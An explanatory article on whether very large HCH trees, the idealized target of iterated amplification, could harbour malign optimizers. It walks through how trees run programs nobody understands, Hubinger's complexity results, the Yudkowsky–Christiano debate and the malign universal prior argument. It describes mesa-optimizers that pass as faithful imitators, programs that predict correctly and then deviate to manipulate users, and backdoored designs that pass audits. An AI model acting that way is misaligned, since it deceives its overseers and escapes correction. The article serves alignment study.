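# Malign optimizers inside very large HCH trees

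## What an HCH tree is and what a malign optimizer inside it would be

HCH is an idealized question-answering system made entirely of people. One person receives a question and may put sub-questions to helpers. Each helper is a copy of that person and can ask further helpers in turn, forming a tree that can grow enormously large. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Researchers in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend) are interested in HCH because it is the limit of one proposed method of training AI. Some of them worry that, even if every person in the tree has good intentions, a large enough tree might carry out a process with goals that nobody in it holds, and that this process might distort the tree's answers. Most of the argument about this is informal and appears in forum posts.

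### How the recursion works

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post that first appeared in January 2016, starts with a person called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if Hugh had the machine. Written as a recursion:

HCH(q) = the answer Hugh gives to q when Hugh may put questions to HCH.

*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) gives a small example in which someone has to say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, helped only by a weak assistant that cannot answer the question directly. The person asks the assistant how solubility is measured, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. In HCH, each of those three questions would go to another Hugh, who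 could answer from memory or split the question again.

Suppose that every node (one person in the tree, answering one question) asks ten sub-questions, and that the tree ends six levels below the top. The top level has one person, the next has 10, and the levels below have 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000, for a total of 1,111,111 people. The million at the bottom answer unaided. Each person on the level above combines ten answers into one and passes it up, and after five rounds of this the person at the top has ten answers to work from. Each person reads at most one question and ten answers.

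*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, which researched such schemes, gives each person in the tree 15 minutes and assumes that every sub-question is answered instantly. Without that assumption, the whole tree would have to finish within the top person's 15 minutes. The review also limits the total number of calls, and each node divides its share among its sub-questions. HCH proper is the case with no limit.

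If the tree has unlimited depth and Hugh always passes his question on unchanged, nobody does any work, as readers pointed out under Christiano's post. Hugh has to pass on smaller questions than the one he received. Another reader, cousin_it, noted that a recursive definition can have many solutions, some possibly strange. For example, HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition when the chain of questions need not end, and that ruling out a bad solution would take work. A tree of fixed depth avoids this problem because the answers at the bottom depend on nothing further down and determine all the answers above them. The worry about malign optimizers, however, applies to finite trees too.

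It is uncertain how much such a tree could do. Christiano, who writes on the forums as paulfchristiano, offered HCH as his best precise specification of "a human's enlightened judgment", but in Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of the same text, he calls it a pretty problematic model. He was once asked about a tree with ten levels, ten queries per node and a day of thought for each person, which would take about 1.1 billion people. He guessed that it might start without calculus and arrive at general relativity, at least if nodes could also pass references to data they had not read. He added that most people were less optimistic. The questioner was one of them, reasoning that a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus.

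### Why a fault in the ideal would matter

Nobody can build a tree from a million copies of Hugh, but iterated amplification is a way of training a model towards the answers that such a tree would give. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. M is trained to imitate Amp(M). As M improves, the human has a better model to consult, so Amp(M) improves too, and M learns to imitate the improved version. If this process converges, M and Amp(M) give the same answers, which is the recursion that defines HCH. Real humans are too slow to supply all the training examples, so in the implementation reported in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), a second model learns how the human picks sub-questions and combines the answers, then generates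 the training data in the human's place.

Christiano gives a short argument for why repeated amplification should lead to something like HCH. The argument starts with a system that answers nothing. Amplifying it once gives a procedure that calls only on the human. Amplifying again gives a procedure that calls on the human and the first procedure. Since the first procedure calls only on the human, the second can be rewritten as a longer procedure that also uses the human alone. The same holds at every later stage. Christiano states, without proof, that under what he describes as simple ergodicity assumptions (roughly, that the starting point stops mattering after enough rounds), the sequence converges to a fixed point "very similar to HCH".

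Actual training will never reach this limit, which, as Hubinger notes, requires infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. But HCH is still what the training aims at, so more data or a better training algorithm won't remove its faults. If HCH gives a harmful answer to some question, a model that imitates HCH perfectly will give the same answer.

A malign optimizer could therefore appear in two places, in a trained model or in the HCH tree itself. Hubinger distinguishes outer alignment, which here means whether HCH is a safe training objective, from inner alignment, which is whether training produces a model that pursues that objective. Even if HCH were flawless, training might produce a model that passes for an imitator of HCH while pursuing an objective of its own. That optimizer would be in the model's weights. An optimizer in the tree would not depend on any model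 having been trained. If the tree consisted of a million real people, the optimizer would be a pattern in the messages they sent one another. Hubinger's proposed remedy for a bad model also relies on the tree, because the overseer who inspects the model M for deception is Amp(M), a human with access to a version of M, which approximates HCH. If HCH can contain a malign optimizer, the overseer may be unsafe too.

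Hubinger hopes that in HCH "all the optimization power is coming from the humans", since HCH consists only of humans and its designers control what those humans do. A malign optimizer in the tree would mean that this hope had failed. The possibility is less obvious in HCH than in some of its variants, such as Christiano's max-HCH, in which a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the output that a person who can consult max-HCH would rate most highly. Max-HCH contains a powerful optimizer by design, whereas plain HCH has only people reading questions and writing answers.

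### Optimizers, wrong answers and steered answers

An optimizer is a process that searches among possibilities for those that score well by some objective. A route planner that compares roads by travel time is an optimizer, and so is a person looking for a cheap flight. Optimization isn't harmful in itself, and a tree that answers hard questions will presumably contain a lot of it.

Sometimes one optimizer produces another. A reference entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of this discussion, calls the product a mesa-optimizer and the producer a base optimizer. Researchers were first thinking of machine learning, where gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error) might produce a network that runs its own search in pursuit of goals its developers did not choose. The standard example is natural selection, which optimizes for reproduction and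 produced human beings, who optimize for many other things.

Such optimizers are called "daemons" in older posts. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* describes the evolutionary case in more detail. Selection kept brains because the goals they pursued at first matched reproductive fitness well. Once brains began to create and share ideas, their abilities grew very fast, their circumstances changed, and their goals no longer matched the copying of DNA. None of this requires selection to have favoured a less fit organism, which makes it a disturbing precedent for a tree in which no person makes a mistake. But it is only an analogy. Selection had billions of years and a population of replicators to work on, and someone would have to show that an HCH tree offers anything comparable.

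A malign optimizer is an optimizer inside a system that steers the system's output towards goals the system's operators do not share. A mesa-optimizer, which is an optimizer produced by training, is not always malign, since its goals may happen to match those of its makers. A malign optimizer might also enter an HCH tree without being produced by training, if a node comes across one among the many items the tree is searching through.

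Whether the tree can come across such an item depends on what it searches. A search through a railway timetable returns only trains, but an open-ended search through all programs, texts or plans may come across optimizers, or items that manipulate whoever reads them. Among the conditions under which no daemon should arise, Arbital lists a search space too restricted to contain one, however strong the search. Its example is three-layer neural networks with no feedback loops and fewer than a trillion neurons, which would probably never produce a daemon. A space that includes every computer program offers no such protection. Another of Arbital's conditions is that the search pressure be reliably too weak to create a daemon, so a broad search that looks at a few hundred candidates is less worrying than one that looks at trillions.

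A malign optimizer also does a different kind of harm than a mistake does. Suppose somebody asks the tree to design a computer. If one node misplaces a decimal point and the machine overheats, the tree has simply given a wrong answer. A malign optimizer steers the answer, putting a flaw in the design because of what the flaw will bring about later. Christiano, discussing his post *Towards formalizing universality*, gives the deliberately crude example of a backdoor that lets an attacker take over the computer. The design may be excellent in every other respect.

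Majority voting works better against mistakes than against steered answers. Mistakes tend to be scattered. If three copies of a node each err independently one time in a hundred, at least two of them err together only about three times in ten thousand, so a majority vote removes most of the errors. The flaws in steered answers all push toward the same result, and a process that selects answers for their effect will, if it is capable enough, select answers that survive the vote.

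### The exact claim

In *Implicit consequentialism*, a short 2016 entry, Christiano considers a machine that does exactly what its user would tell it to do. He argues that such a machine adds no new goals to the world, because all its goal-directed reasoning passes through the user's mind. But he adds that the system "may be optimizing internally, and is itself optimized", and that its designers have to aim for all of that optimization to reflect what the user wants. HCH is a machine of this sort that does a very large amount of internal computation.

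The claim is that there could be an HCH tree in which every node means well and follows its instructions, but whose output serves a goal that no node has, because some subcomputation selects for outputs that serve it. A subcomputation is any process that part of the tree carries out, whether or not a node understands it as a whole. Someone can accept that such a tree is possible and still think such trees are rare, or that better instructions would prevent the problem.

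Knowledge can be spread over a tree so that no node has it. Christiano requires this when he asks how people who have one day each, and have never seen calculus, could together write a good textbook on general relativity. Failures can be spread out too. Ought describes a tree where nobody does anything that looks like a mistake to them, yet the whole computation breaks down because no one sees the big picture. *Towards formalizing universality* similarly warns that a team may behave badly on unusual inputs even if the designers shelter each member from them. Neither text shows that the bad behaviour would be directed at anything, which is the harder part of the claim. Rohin Shah, who summarised Christiano's later post on the subject for the Alignment Newsletter, wrote that he would benefit from a more concrete example of how malicious optimization could run "on top of" the people in the tree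 when those people see only inputs that they can handle safely.

The claim does not cover several other ways HCH can fail. A user might enter a paragraph crafted to talk Hugh into a harmful reply. The user searched for that paragraph outside the tree, and a tree of one person would be just as exposed. Honest people can also coordinate badly. For example, one node might report a figure in thousands and the node above might read it as units, which would make the total wrong without serving anyone's goals. The people may also change. Long reflection on a moral question might lead nodes to convictions that Hugh would initially have rejected. The output would then serve goals that Hugh did not start with, but somebody in the tree would actually hold those goals, and one could find them by asking.

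### Three ways in

The literature suggests three sources of malign optimizers in an HCH tree. One is a search for programs. A node that wants good forecasts might have the tree search for a program that correctly answers a large set of past questions, then use it on future ones. Christiano discusses this procedure in *Towards formalizing universality* as a hard test of whether a question-answering system can keep up with everything a computation has worked out. The danger for HCH is that the winning program may itself be an optimizer that predicts well on the past questions and does something else when the answer matters.

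The tree might instead search for plans, advice or simulated experts. In one scheme from the same post, HCH looks through all pieces of advice up to a certain length, chooses the one that scores highest as information about the question, and uses it to answer. The highest-scoring text may be the one that best persuades its judges rather than the one that best informs them. The answer can then be steered without a hidden agent, because the search itself optimizes for the judges' approval.

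In both of these cases some node asks for the search. The remaining possibility is selection that nobody intended. People in a tree pass on ideas, phrasings and methods, and those repeated more often become more common, whatever the reason. Christiano calls this memetic selection. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of his argument puts the number of people at 10^100, which is what ten sub-questions per node would give after a hundred levels, and says that selection at that scale should be much stronger than the evolution that produced humans. This comparison rests only on the size of the tree. It leaves open whether ideas would be copied and varied over enough generations for selection to build anything, given that a node in HCH hears only from the person who asked and the helpers who answered.

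## How a tree of people can run a computation that none of them understands

A node can answer a question correctly without knowing what the answer is for. A large tree can therefore carry out a long computation in which each person does a little clerical work and nobody knows what the whole computation does. For example, the tree can run a computer program or search through every possible answer to a question.

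### Running a program

A running program's state is everything in its memory plus its place in the instructions. A fixed rule turns each state into the next one. Suppose that the whole state fits in a message and that a person can apply the rule once by hand. A node then receives a state and the question "What will this state be after 2^k steps?" If k is 0, the node applies the rule once and returns the result. Otherwise, it asks one child for the state after half that number of steps. It then gives that new state to another child, asks for the state after the same number of steps again, and returns the answer.

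The rule "halve the number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one", applied eight times starting from 7, gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13 and 40. In the tree, the person at the top asks for four steps from 7 and gets 17, then asks for four steps from 17 and gets 40. The person who receives the second request splits it into two steps from 17, which give 26, and two steps from 26, which give 40. Splitting every request down to single steps takes fifteen people. The person who works out two steps from 26 doesn't know where the run began, how long it will last or who wants the result.

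The method works for any run whose length is a power of two. It is correct for one step because the node applies the rule directly. If it is correct for some number of steps, it is also correct for twice that number, because the node has the shorter run done twice, end to end. Each extra level of the tree doubles the length of the run. At a depth of 40, the tree carries out 2^40 steps, or about 1.1 trillion, and uses about 2.2 trillion people. Nobody can start the second half of a run before the first half is finished, so at one minute a step, real people would need about two million years. HCH, as an idealization, ignores this delay.

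The size of a message limits which programs the tree can run in this way. A message of about 1,250 characters holds 10,000 bits (zeros and ones), so it can describe at most 2^10,000 different states. A program that has run for that many steps has either stopped or begun to repeat itself. A tree 10,000 levels deep can therefore run any program of this size to its end. The person applying the rule would do the same kind of work whether the program played chess, forecast the weather, or looked for ways to deceive whoever reads its output.

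### Trying every possibility

Suppose a committee with a fixed budget must choose which of 20 proposed projects to fund. A string of 20 bits can record any decision, with a 1 for each project funded and a 0 for each one refused. A node receives the first few bits and must find the best way to complete the string. It asks one child for the best completion that funds the next project and another for the best completion that refuses it, then passes up whichever has the higher score. At the bottom of the tree, where all 20 bits are fixed, each node adds up the costs and benefits and gives a score of zero to any selection that exceeds the budget.

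This tree has 2^20 (1,048,576) people at the bottom, who each score one selection. The 1,048,575 people above them only compare pairs of scores. People at the same level work in parallel, so the search takes about as long as 21 people working one after another. The answer is certain to be the best selection by the committee's measure, although nobody has compared more than two selections or thought about why the winning one is good.

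With 100 bits, or about 12 characters of ordinary text, the bottom row has about 10^30 people. To search through every text of 100 characters, the tree would need to be 800 levels deep, with more than 10^240 people at the bottom. Nobody could build such a tree, but the definition of HCH allows it, so anyone arguing about what HCH would do in the limit has to take it into account.

Some of HCH's defenders rely on searches like this one. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his proposals, Alex Zhu (2018) asks how people could break up a task as intuitive as playing the board game Go, and answers that HCH can perform an exponential tree search. A node lists the legal moves, asks a child to evaluate the position after each one, and picks the best for the player whose turn it is. The tree would play perfectly even if everyone in it were a beginner.

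The two methods can also be combined. A node at the bottom of a search can treat its string of bits as a program and ask a further tree to run it. The whole tree then tries every program up to a certain length.

### How much an HCH tree can compute

Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length n of the question. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) applies these classes to several proposals for training AI, including HCH. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had earlier done the same for debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Four of the classes matter for HCH, and each contains all the problems in the classes listed before it.

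| Class | Yes-or-no problems in it | What reaches it, on Hubinger's account |
|---|---|---|
| P | Those that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | A model that imitates one person without helpers |
| PSPACE | Those that need an amount of memory that grows like a fixed power of n, however long they take | Weak HCH |
| EXP | Those that a computer can solve in at most about 2^m steps, where m grows like a fixed power of n | Weak HCH |
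| R | All those that some program always settles in the end | Strong HCH |

In weak HCH, people can only send one another questions and answers written out in full, as in both examples above. Zhu says strong HCH also lets people talk to each other directly and share an external memory. Hubinger's version of strong HCH adds only pointers, references to stored text of any length that a person can look into without reading the whole. Most people who write "HCH" mean the weak kind, according to Zhu, whereas Christiano had come to mean the strong kind.

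Hubinger treats the human as a procedure that on its own can solve any problem in P and nothing harder. The human can also consult the model, and the time the model takes is not counted. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for each problem in that class, the human could follow some strategy that would make a perfectly trained model answer correctly. For iterated amplification, a perfectly trained model is one that satisfies the HCH recursion.

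The proof for PSPACE uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a long tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules. It can run any program, given enough tape. Each person in the tree receives the machine's current state and the contents of its tape, carries out one step, and hands the result to the next person. The person who sees the machine stop reports "accept" or "reject", and everyone above passes the verdict up. This works for any problem in PSPACE because the tape is always short enough to copy into a message. Hubinger's version is a single chain with one person per step, so a trillion steps would need a trillion people in a row. The halving method can run the same number of steps at a depth of 40.

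Solving a problem in EXP may need a tape too long for any message. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), avoids this by having nodes ask about the tape instead of sending it. A node can ask for the machine's state and the symbol under its head after i steps, or for the symbol j places from the head after i steps. The node that receives either question can answer it by asking a few similar questions about step i − 1, and at step 0 the answers are known. The numbers i and j may be enormous, but they are short to write down. Step 10^30, for example, takes only 31 digits. The person at the top works out a number of steps by which the machine must have stopped, and asks for its state at that point.

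The printed proof has a small error. For the cell that the head has just left, the rule returns the symbol from before the machine wrote over it. The node should instead look up the new symbol in the machine's table, which makes the proof work. A reader commenting on Hubinger's earlier post had also sketched a proof of the same result, using questions about fixed positions on the tape.

If every question in the EXP method goes to a new person, a run of just 100 steps would take more than 10^30 people, because each question about the machine's state leads to three questions about the step before. The halving method can carry out 128 steps with 255 people. The EXP method also needs a tree as deep as the run is long. If the depth grows only as a fixed power of n, weak HCH cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because one clerk could work through the tree branch by branch and remember only the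 branch in progress. So the PSPACE result is more relevant for trees of tens or hundreds of levels.

With pointers, the tape can be any length. Hubinger stores it as a chain of linked entries, so a node can carry out a step by changing the entries near the head without copying the rest. This version of HCH can solve any problem in R without anyone having to read more than a few symbols of the tape.

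Readers of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* disputed how such results apply to real systems. A person can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P, but can solve small cases of problems thought to lie outside P. One commenter argued that since nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P in practice, nobody will ever build a perfectly trained model of this kind, and safety arguments that assume such a model won't apply to real systems. Hubinger broadly agreed and concluded that the proposals also need guarantees that hold for imperfect models. He defended the proofs as analogies that give some idea of how powerful each proposal is in theory.

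Another reader found these proofs less convincing than the original one for debate, because they simulate Turing machines and he did not expect any of the proposals to work that way in practice. His objection matters for malign optimizers because Hubinger shows that HCH is powerful by having people act as the parts of a machine, with no idea what the machine is doing. His proofs don't establish that HCH would be equally powerful if every node had to understand the purpose of its work.

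### Whether good intentions carry over to the whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, pressed this point against Christiano in 2018, and Christiano inserted replies into the text. Yudkowsky expected them both to accept that a system made of well-intentioned parts need not behave well as a whole. In his example, if good people operate the elements of a Turing machine and nobody has an overall view, their goodness does not make the machine good. He concluded that any argument for the safety of such a system needs a further assumption, and said he did not know which one Christiano wanted to use.

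Yudkowsky drew a comparison with the Chinese room, a thought experiment published by the philosopher John Searle in 1980. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for handling Chinese symbols, producing replies that read like a fluent speaker's. Searle used the case to argue that following a program is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky turned the argument around, reasoning that if the whole room can understand Chinese when the person inside does not, then the person has no control over what the room says. When the room orders a meal, the person's taste in food has no effect on the order. In 1978, Ned Block had proposed something closer to an HCH tree, in which a billion people with two-way radios together do the work of one brain. Block was asking whether such a nation would have a mind. The worry about HCH depends only on the weaker claim that the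 nation's behaviour could serve aims that no citizen has.

Giving people discretion does not solve the problem. Yudkowsky supposed that the machine's operators could write a different symbol whenever they chose. They still could not steer it towards good ends, because they would not know which symbols led there. Similarly, the person asked for two steps from 26 is free to refuse or to return 41, but has no reason to do either.

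Yudkowsky used the name "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" for an arrangement Christiano had described to him, in which people live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other people, and nobody sees the whole. He asked how it could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. In his example, each person starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end. He chose this invention because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the idea in a design. He could not see how such people would manage it unless they were in effect running an artificial intelligence they did not understand, in which case their good intentions would not carry over to it.

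Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned neurons is aligned. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because of particular optimization pressures within it. He hoped to start with weak agents that contain no problematic optimization, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without adding any, and repeat. He conceded that "even if the agents are aligned, they can implement unaligned optimization", and said that amplification works only if it can avoid this. He thought their real disagreement was about how far people can break up intellectual work, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where they expected different results.

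Yudkowsky's objection applies to people who have too little time to understand the work they take part in, as most nodes in a deep tree do, rather than to large groups of good people in general. He believed that a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things, though some things might still go wrong. People who live for years can learn calculus and then judge what others are doing with it.

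Zhu's FAQ contains material for both sides. In support of Christiano, it says that all difficult insights are chains of smaller, easier ones. Zhu's example is Fermat's last theorem. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and each drop of 20 points made the work take a hundred times longer. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need two billion years. The factor of a hundred is an assumption, and the example concerns one person who keeps learning, so it doesn't show that people who start afresh each day could do the same.

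The FAQ also covers how HCH could design a rocket if the human did not know calculus. Zhu expects this to be difficult for weak HCH. In strong HCH, the shared memory would hold the accumulated knowledge, and the people would be workers implementing a higher-level cognitive system, "much like ants in an ant colony". Zhu admits to being somewhat confused about the details. This arrangement is close to what Yudkowsky feared, since an ant does not understand what its colony is doing. According to the FAQ, one of Christiano's open problems is whether people can safely break up every task that matters without in effect building an AI "out of human transistors".

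A tree of well-meaning people can also pursue the wrong goal when nobody is running a program. In an example of Zhu's, the operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of helpers proposes increasing the number of views but doesn't pass on the reason. Another group then pursues that goal competently, perhaps by counting each view three times. All of them are trying to help, but the tree has optimized for something the operator did not want.

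In a critique of Christiano's framework, Stuart Armstrong argued that this is hard to avoid. Whether a task is harmless depends on its context. Killing a pigeon may be acceptable in a city overrun with them, but not if the bird is the last male passenger pigeon. To know that its work is harmless, a helper needs either the whole context or instructions that cover every trade-off it might meet. Sending everyone the whole context would defeat the purpose of dividing up the work, and Armstrong thought that writing complete instructions for anything complicated would be as hard as the alignment problem. He also denied that amplification could "preserve" alignment, since an agent is aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, is safe as long as it has no influence over which messages people send. An amplified system takes on new tasks and has more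 options, so its predecessor's good behaviour on the old tasks does not show that the new system is aligned.

A commenter replied to Armstrong that Christiano wanted agents to be corrigible, meaning disposed to keep their overseers informed and in control, and was not relying on each agent having the right values. Corrigibility is less demanding, and it might deal with the YouTube case, since a helper who was unsure why anyone wanted more views could say so. It helps less with the program example, because people can report only what they know, and the person who works out two steps from 26 has nothing to report except the number 40.

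More careful work would not help either. Christiano's plans include reliability amplification, which combines agents that are right, say, 80 per cent of the time into a group that is almost always right. This would make a tree much better at running any program without errors, including a malign one. If the tree ran a malign program this way, an auditor who checked every message would find that all trillion steps were correct.

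A search that nobody understands can still be safe if something outside it scores the results. Yudkowsky gave the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program in which a neural network learns to predict the results of a search and then guides a better search. Nobody has to follow its reasoning, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Most of the questions that people would put to HCH have no such rules, and the scores at the bottom of the tree would come from human judgement. If those scores are systematically wrong, everyone higher up will compare them correctly and still pass the error to the top.

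### What the argument proves

The halving method shows that HCH can run a malign computation. Somebody could write a program that gives good advice until it gets a certain kind of question, and then gives advice that serves its author. If the program's state fits in a message, a tree of well-meaning people can run it and return its output without any of them sharing the author's goal or making a mistake.

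The conclusion that an HCH tree could run a malign computation is weak, because the same is true of every general-purpose computer. A laptop can run malicious software, and so could one patient person with enough paper. Whether any of them does harm depends on which programs it actually runs. Hubinger's results are similarly limited. They show that some strategy would let HCH solve a given problem, but leave open whether Hugh would choose that strategy. Yudkowsky's Turing machine example refutes the claim that a system made of aligned parts is always aligned, but it does not show that misaligned systems are common among those that sensible people would set up.

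In the worked example, somebody also had to write down the rule and the starting state. The people further down the tree cannot tell what they are computing, but the person who starts the run knows that it is a program and can ask where it came from. A rule against running programs that nobody understands would apply to that person, who could follow it.

A rule of that kind is harder to apply when nobody thinks of the work as running a program. The people in Zhu's ant colony would believe they were designing a rocket, each adding notes to a shared memory. Christiano's condition, that no stage should add problematic optimization, would cover this case if people could tell which optimization was problematic. He offered no test for that in 2018, and he listed the need to better understand "the forms of optimization that cause trouble" among the difficulties his approach still faced.

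## When the tree searches for programs that predict well

A request for a forecast can give well-meaning people a reason to run programs that none of them wrote. Suppose somebody gives the tree ten years of readings from a dam's sensors and asks whether the dam will hold through the winter. One node might split the question into smaller ones about concrete and rainfall. Another might have the tree try every program up to a certain length, keep those that print the readings so far, and look at what they print next. The second method needs no knowledge of dams, and in a big enough tree it may forecast better than anyone's reasoning. It approximates the universal prior, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. In a 2016 post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano argued that people who used this ideal to make an important decision might hand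 control of the decision to intelligent beings simulated by the programs.

### The universal prior

Let x be the data so far, written as a string of bits. Each program p for some fixed general-purpose computer gets a weight of 2^−length(p), with the length counted in bits. The prior probability of x is the total weight of the programs that reproduce it:

M(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p) over every program p whose output begins with x.

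Every extra bit halves a program's weight, which is the chance of getting that program by tossing a coin for each bit. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* similarly starts from the chance of drawing a hypothesis at random.

To forecast the next bit, one compares the weight of the programs that continue with a 0 with the weight of those that continue with a 1. Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 13 bits long and prints 0101 followed by only 1s. The shorter program weighs eight times as much, so the forecast gives a probability of 8/9 to a 0. If the next bit is a 0, the 13-bit program no longer fits the data.

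Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which will run forever without printing anything more. A tree can compute a limited version by running every program of up to, say, 1,000 bits for a fixed number of steps, using the methods described above. There are about 10^301 such programs. Each person responsible for a program checks its output against the data and reports its weight and its next bit, and everyone higher up adds the weights together.

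### Worlds inside short programs

The universal prior ignores how long a program runs. A program that simulates a whole universe to predict one small thing can therefore have a large weight if its text is short. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020), which expands on Christiano's argument, uses the example of predicting what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, or the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning, and then read off the keystrokes. The program that simulates the universe may be the shortest, since the universe may have started in a simpler state than any room is in now. A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and print whatever they send out.

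Xu uses an analogy from programming to explain how this last route could be short even though it sounds roundabout. The analogy involves a version of the language Python in which the programmer has to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python has a command that runs quoted text as a program, so for almost any task, the shortest program in the new language would put ordinary Python in quotation marks and use that command to run it. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them all.

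In Christiano's argument, some short programs describe universes with simple laws, and intelligent life evolves and spreads in some of those universes. The inhabitants work out their physics and notice how short a program would describe it. They conclude that their universe has some weight in the universal prior, and that what they do will influence anyone who uses the prior. They look for the places in their universe that a short program would most naturally read from, and write a copy there of the data that some user is trying to predict. They keep the copy accurate until the user has an important decision to make, and then write whatever will lead the user to do what the inhabitants want.

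Xu estimates the length of such a program using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have produced versions 6 to 96 bytes long. To the 6-byte version, Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, which Xu widens to a range of 10 to 1,000. The 8 bytes are a guess, as Xu says, since nobody has found a pattern from which intelligent life develops.

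Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then deviate without containing an extra instruction to switch. The program's text gives the laws of a universe, a starting pattern and a rule for reading the output. The plan to deviate comes from inhabitants who appear only when the program runs, so it doesn't make the program longer than one that only predicts correctly.

### Where a million to one comes from

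Suppose the shortest honest program for the dam takes 1,000 bits, the manipulators' program takes 980, and both reproduce all ten years of readings. The manipulators' program is 20 bits shorter, so it gets 2^20 (1,048,576) times as much weight. This ratio stays the same as long as both programs keep predicting correctly. When they disagree, the forecast gives the manipulators' answer a probability of more than 99.9999 per cent.

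These lengths are invented, and the result depends only on the difference between them. If the manipulators' program were 1,020 bits long, the odds would be a million to one in favour of the honest program.

The figure of 1,000 depends on how many bits it takes to state the laws of our universe and then pick out one set of sensors in it. Picking out the sensors probably takes most of the bits, since the laws may be simple but the sensors are small and sit on one planet among a great many. The figure of 980 has to cover the manipulators' universe, the rule for reading its output, and every choice its inhabitants make. If the inhabitants attempt the scheme only one time in 1,000, that adds about 10 bits. If they pick their target at random from a million candidates, that adds another 20, because most versions of their history would not reproduce these readings.

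Xu argues that the manipulators can pick out the sensors in fewer bits than the honest program because they can ignore most possible data. They care only about users who are making important decisions and whose way of measuring program length makes the manipulators' own universe short to describe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion meets the second condition, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Narrowing the field to one in a million saves 20 bits, and to one in a thousand saves 10 more. The guess about universes could therefore account for the whole 20-bit gap, and so for the million-to-one odds in the example, but Xu says of that guess, "I am not sure".

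The prior also adds up the weights of different programs. About a thousand manipulative programs of 1,010 bits each would together weigh as much as one honest program of 1,000 bits, but only if the inhabitants of all those universes wanted the same answer. Otherwise, their influence might cancel out. Xu replies that weight falls so fast with length that the simplest of these universes may outweigh all the others. Even if 100 universes had equal influence, the inhabitants of each could act with a probability of 1 per cent, which is equivalent to adding less than 7 bits to their program, and usually avoid conflicting with the others.

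### Whether the inhabitants could reach the user

Michael Cohen debated the argument with Christiano in 2021, and Cohen and Hutter return to that exchange in the preprint of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Cohen objected that the inhabitants could never learn how to control the output. In his model, a program writes its output on a tape that it cannot read back. Nothing in the simulated universe depends on that tape, so the inhabitants have no evidence about what is on it. For every program that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally short one writes a 0 instead. He concluded that inhabitants who wanted the next bit to be a 1 would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

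Christiano answered that the optimizers don't need to know which program they are in. Suppose the data so far are 0101101 and they want the user to expect a 1 next. They write 01011011 in as many places and forms as they can. A program that reads this signal with the 0s and 1s swapped outputs 10100100 and is ruled out because the first bit doesn't match the data. Only programs that read the signal correctly are left to predict the eighth bit.

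This seems to answer the objection about 0s and 1s, but the inhabitants must still choose places that short programs read from, and they never find out whether they chose well.

Cohen and Hutter's main objection is that a program could narrow the field to important data without simulating anybody. Compare two ways of reaching the dam's readings:

Manipulators' program = bits for a universe whose inhabitants imitate important data + bits to pick out these readings from all important data.

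Direct program = bits to define "important data" + bits to pick out these readings from all important data.

The second term is the same for both programs, because the inhabitants have to pick out the sensors too. Suppose it is 880 bits and the manipulators' first term is 100 bits, which gives the total of 980. If a program can define "important data" in 60 bits, the direct program takes 940 bits and outweighs the manipulators' program by 2^40, or about a trillion to one. If the definition takes 140 bits, the manipulators' program outweighs the direct one by the same margin. The direct program has no inhabitants who could have a motive to deviate.

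In the 2021 exchange, Cohen put rough numbers on these terms. He allowed 18 bits for inhabitants to arise, 18 for a universe that prints nothing before they do, 40 for them to guess a workable output channel, 15 for them to decide to imitate important data, and 5 for them to decide to deviate later. The total is 96 bits, 66 more than his estimate of 30 for the direct definition, which gives odds of about 7 × 10^19 to one against the manipulators. Christiano thought the comparison strongly favored the manipulators. He expected that for any rule that finds important predictions in a simulated world, there is a simpler rule the inhabitants could exploit, such as one that reads from the highest-energy events. Neither man derived his figures, and Cohen's range for the output channel alone ran from 18 to 150 bits.

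Cohen and Hutter also argue that the scheme is impractical, since it would appeal only to beings who don't mind the resources it takes or having no way to check whether it works. They add that if the manipulators' program were the simplest explanation of a set of observations, we should believe the same about our own lives.

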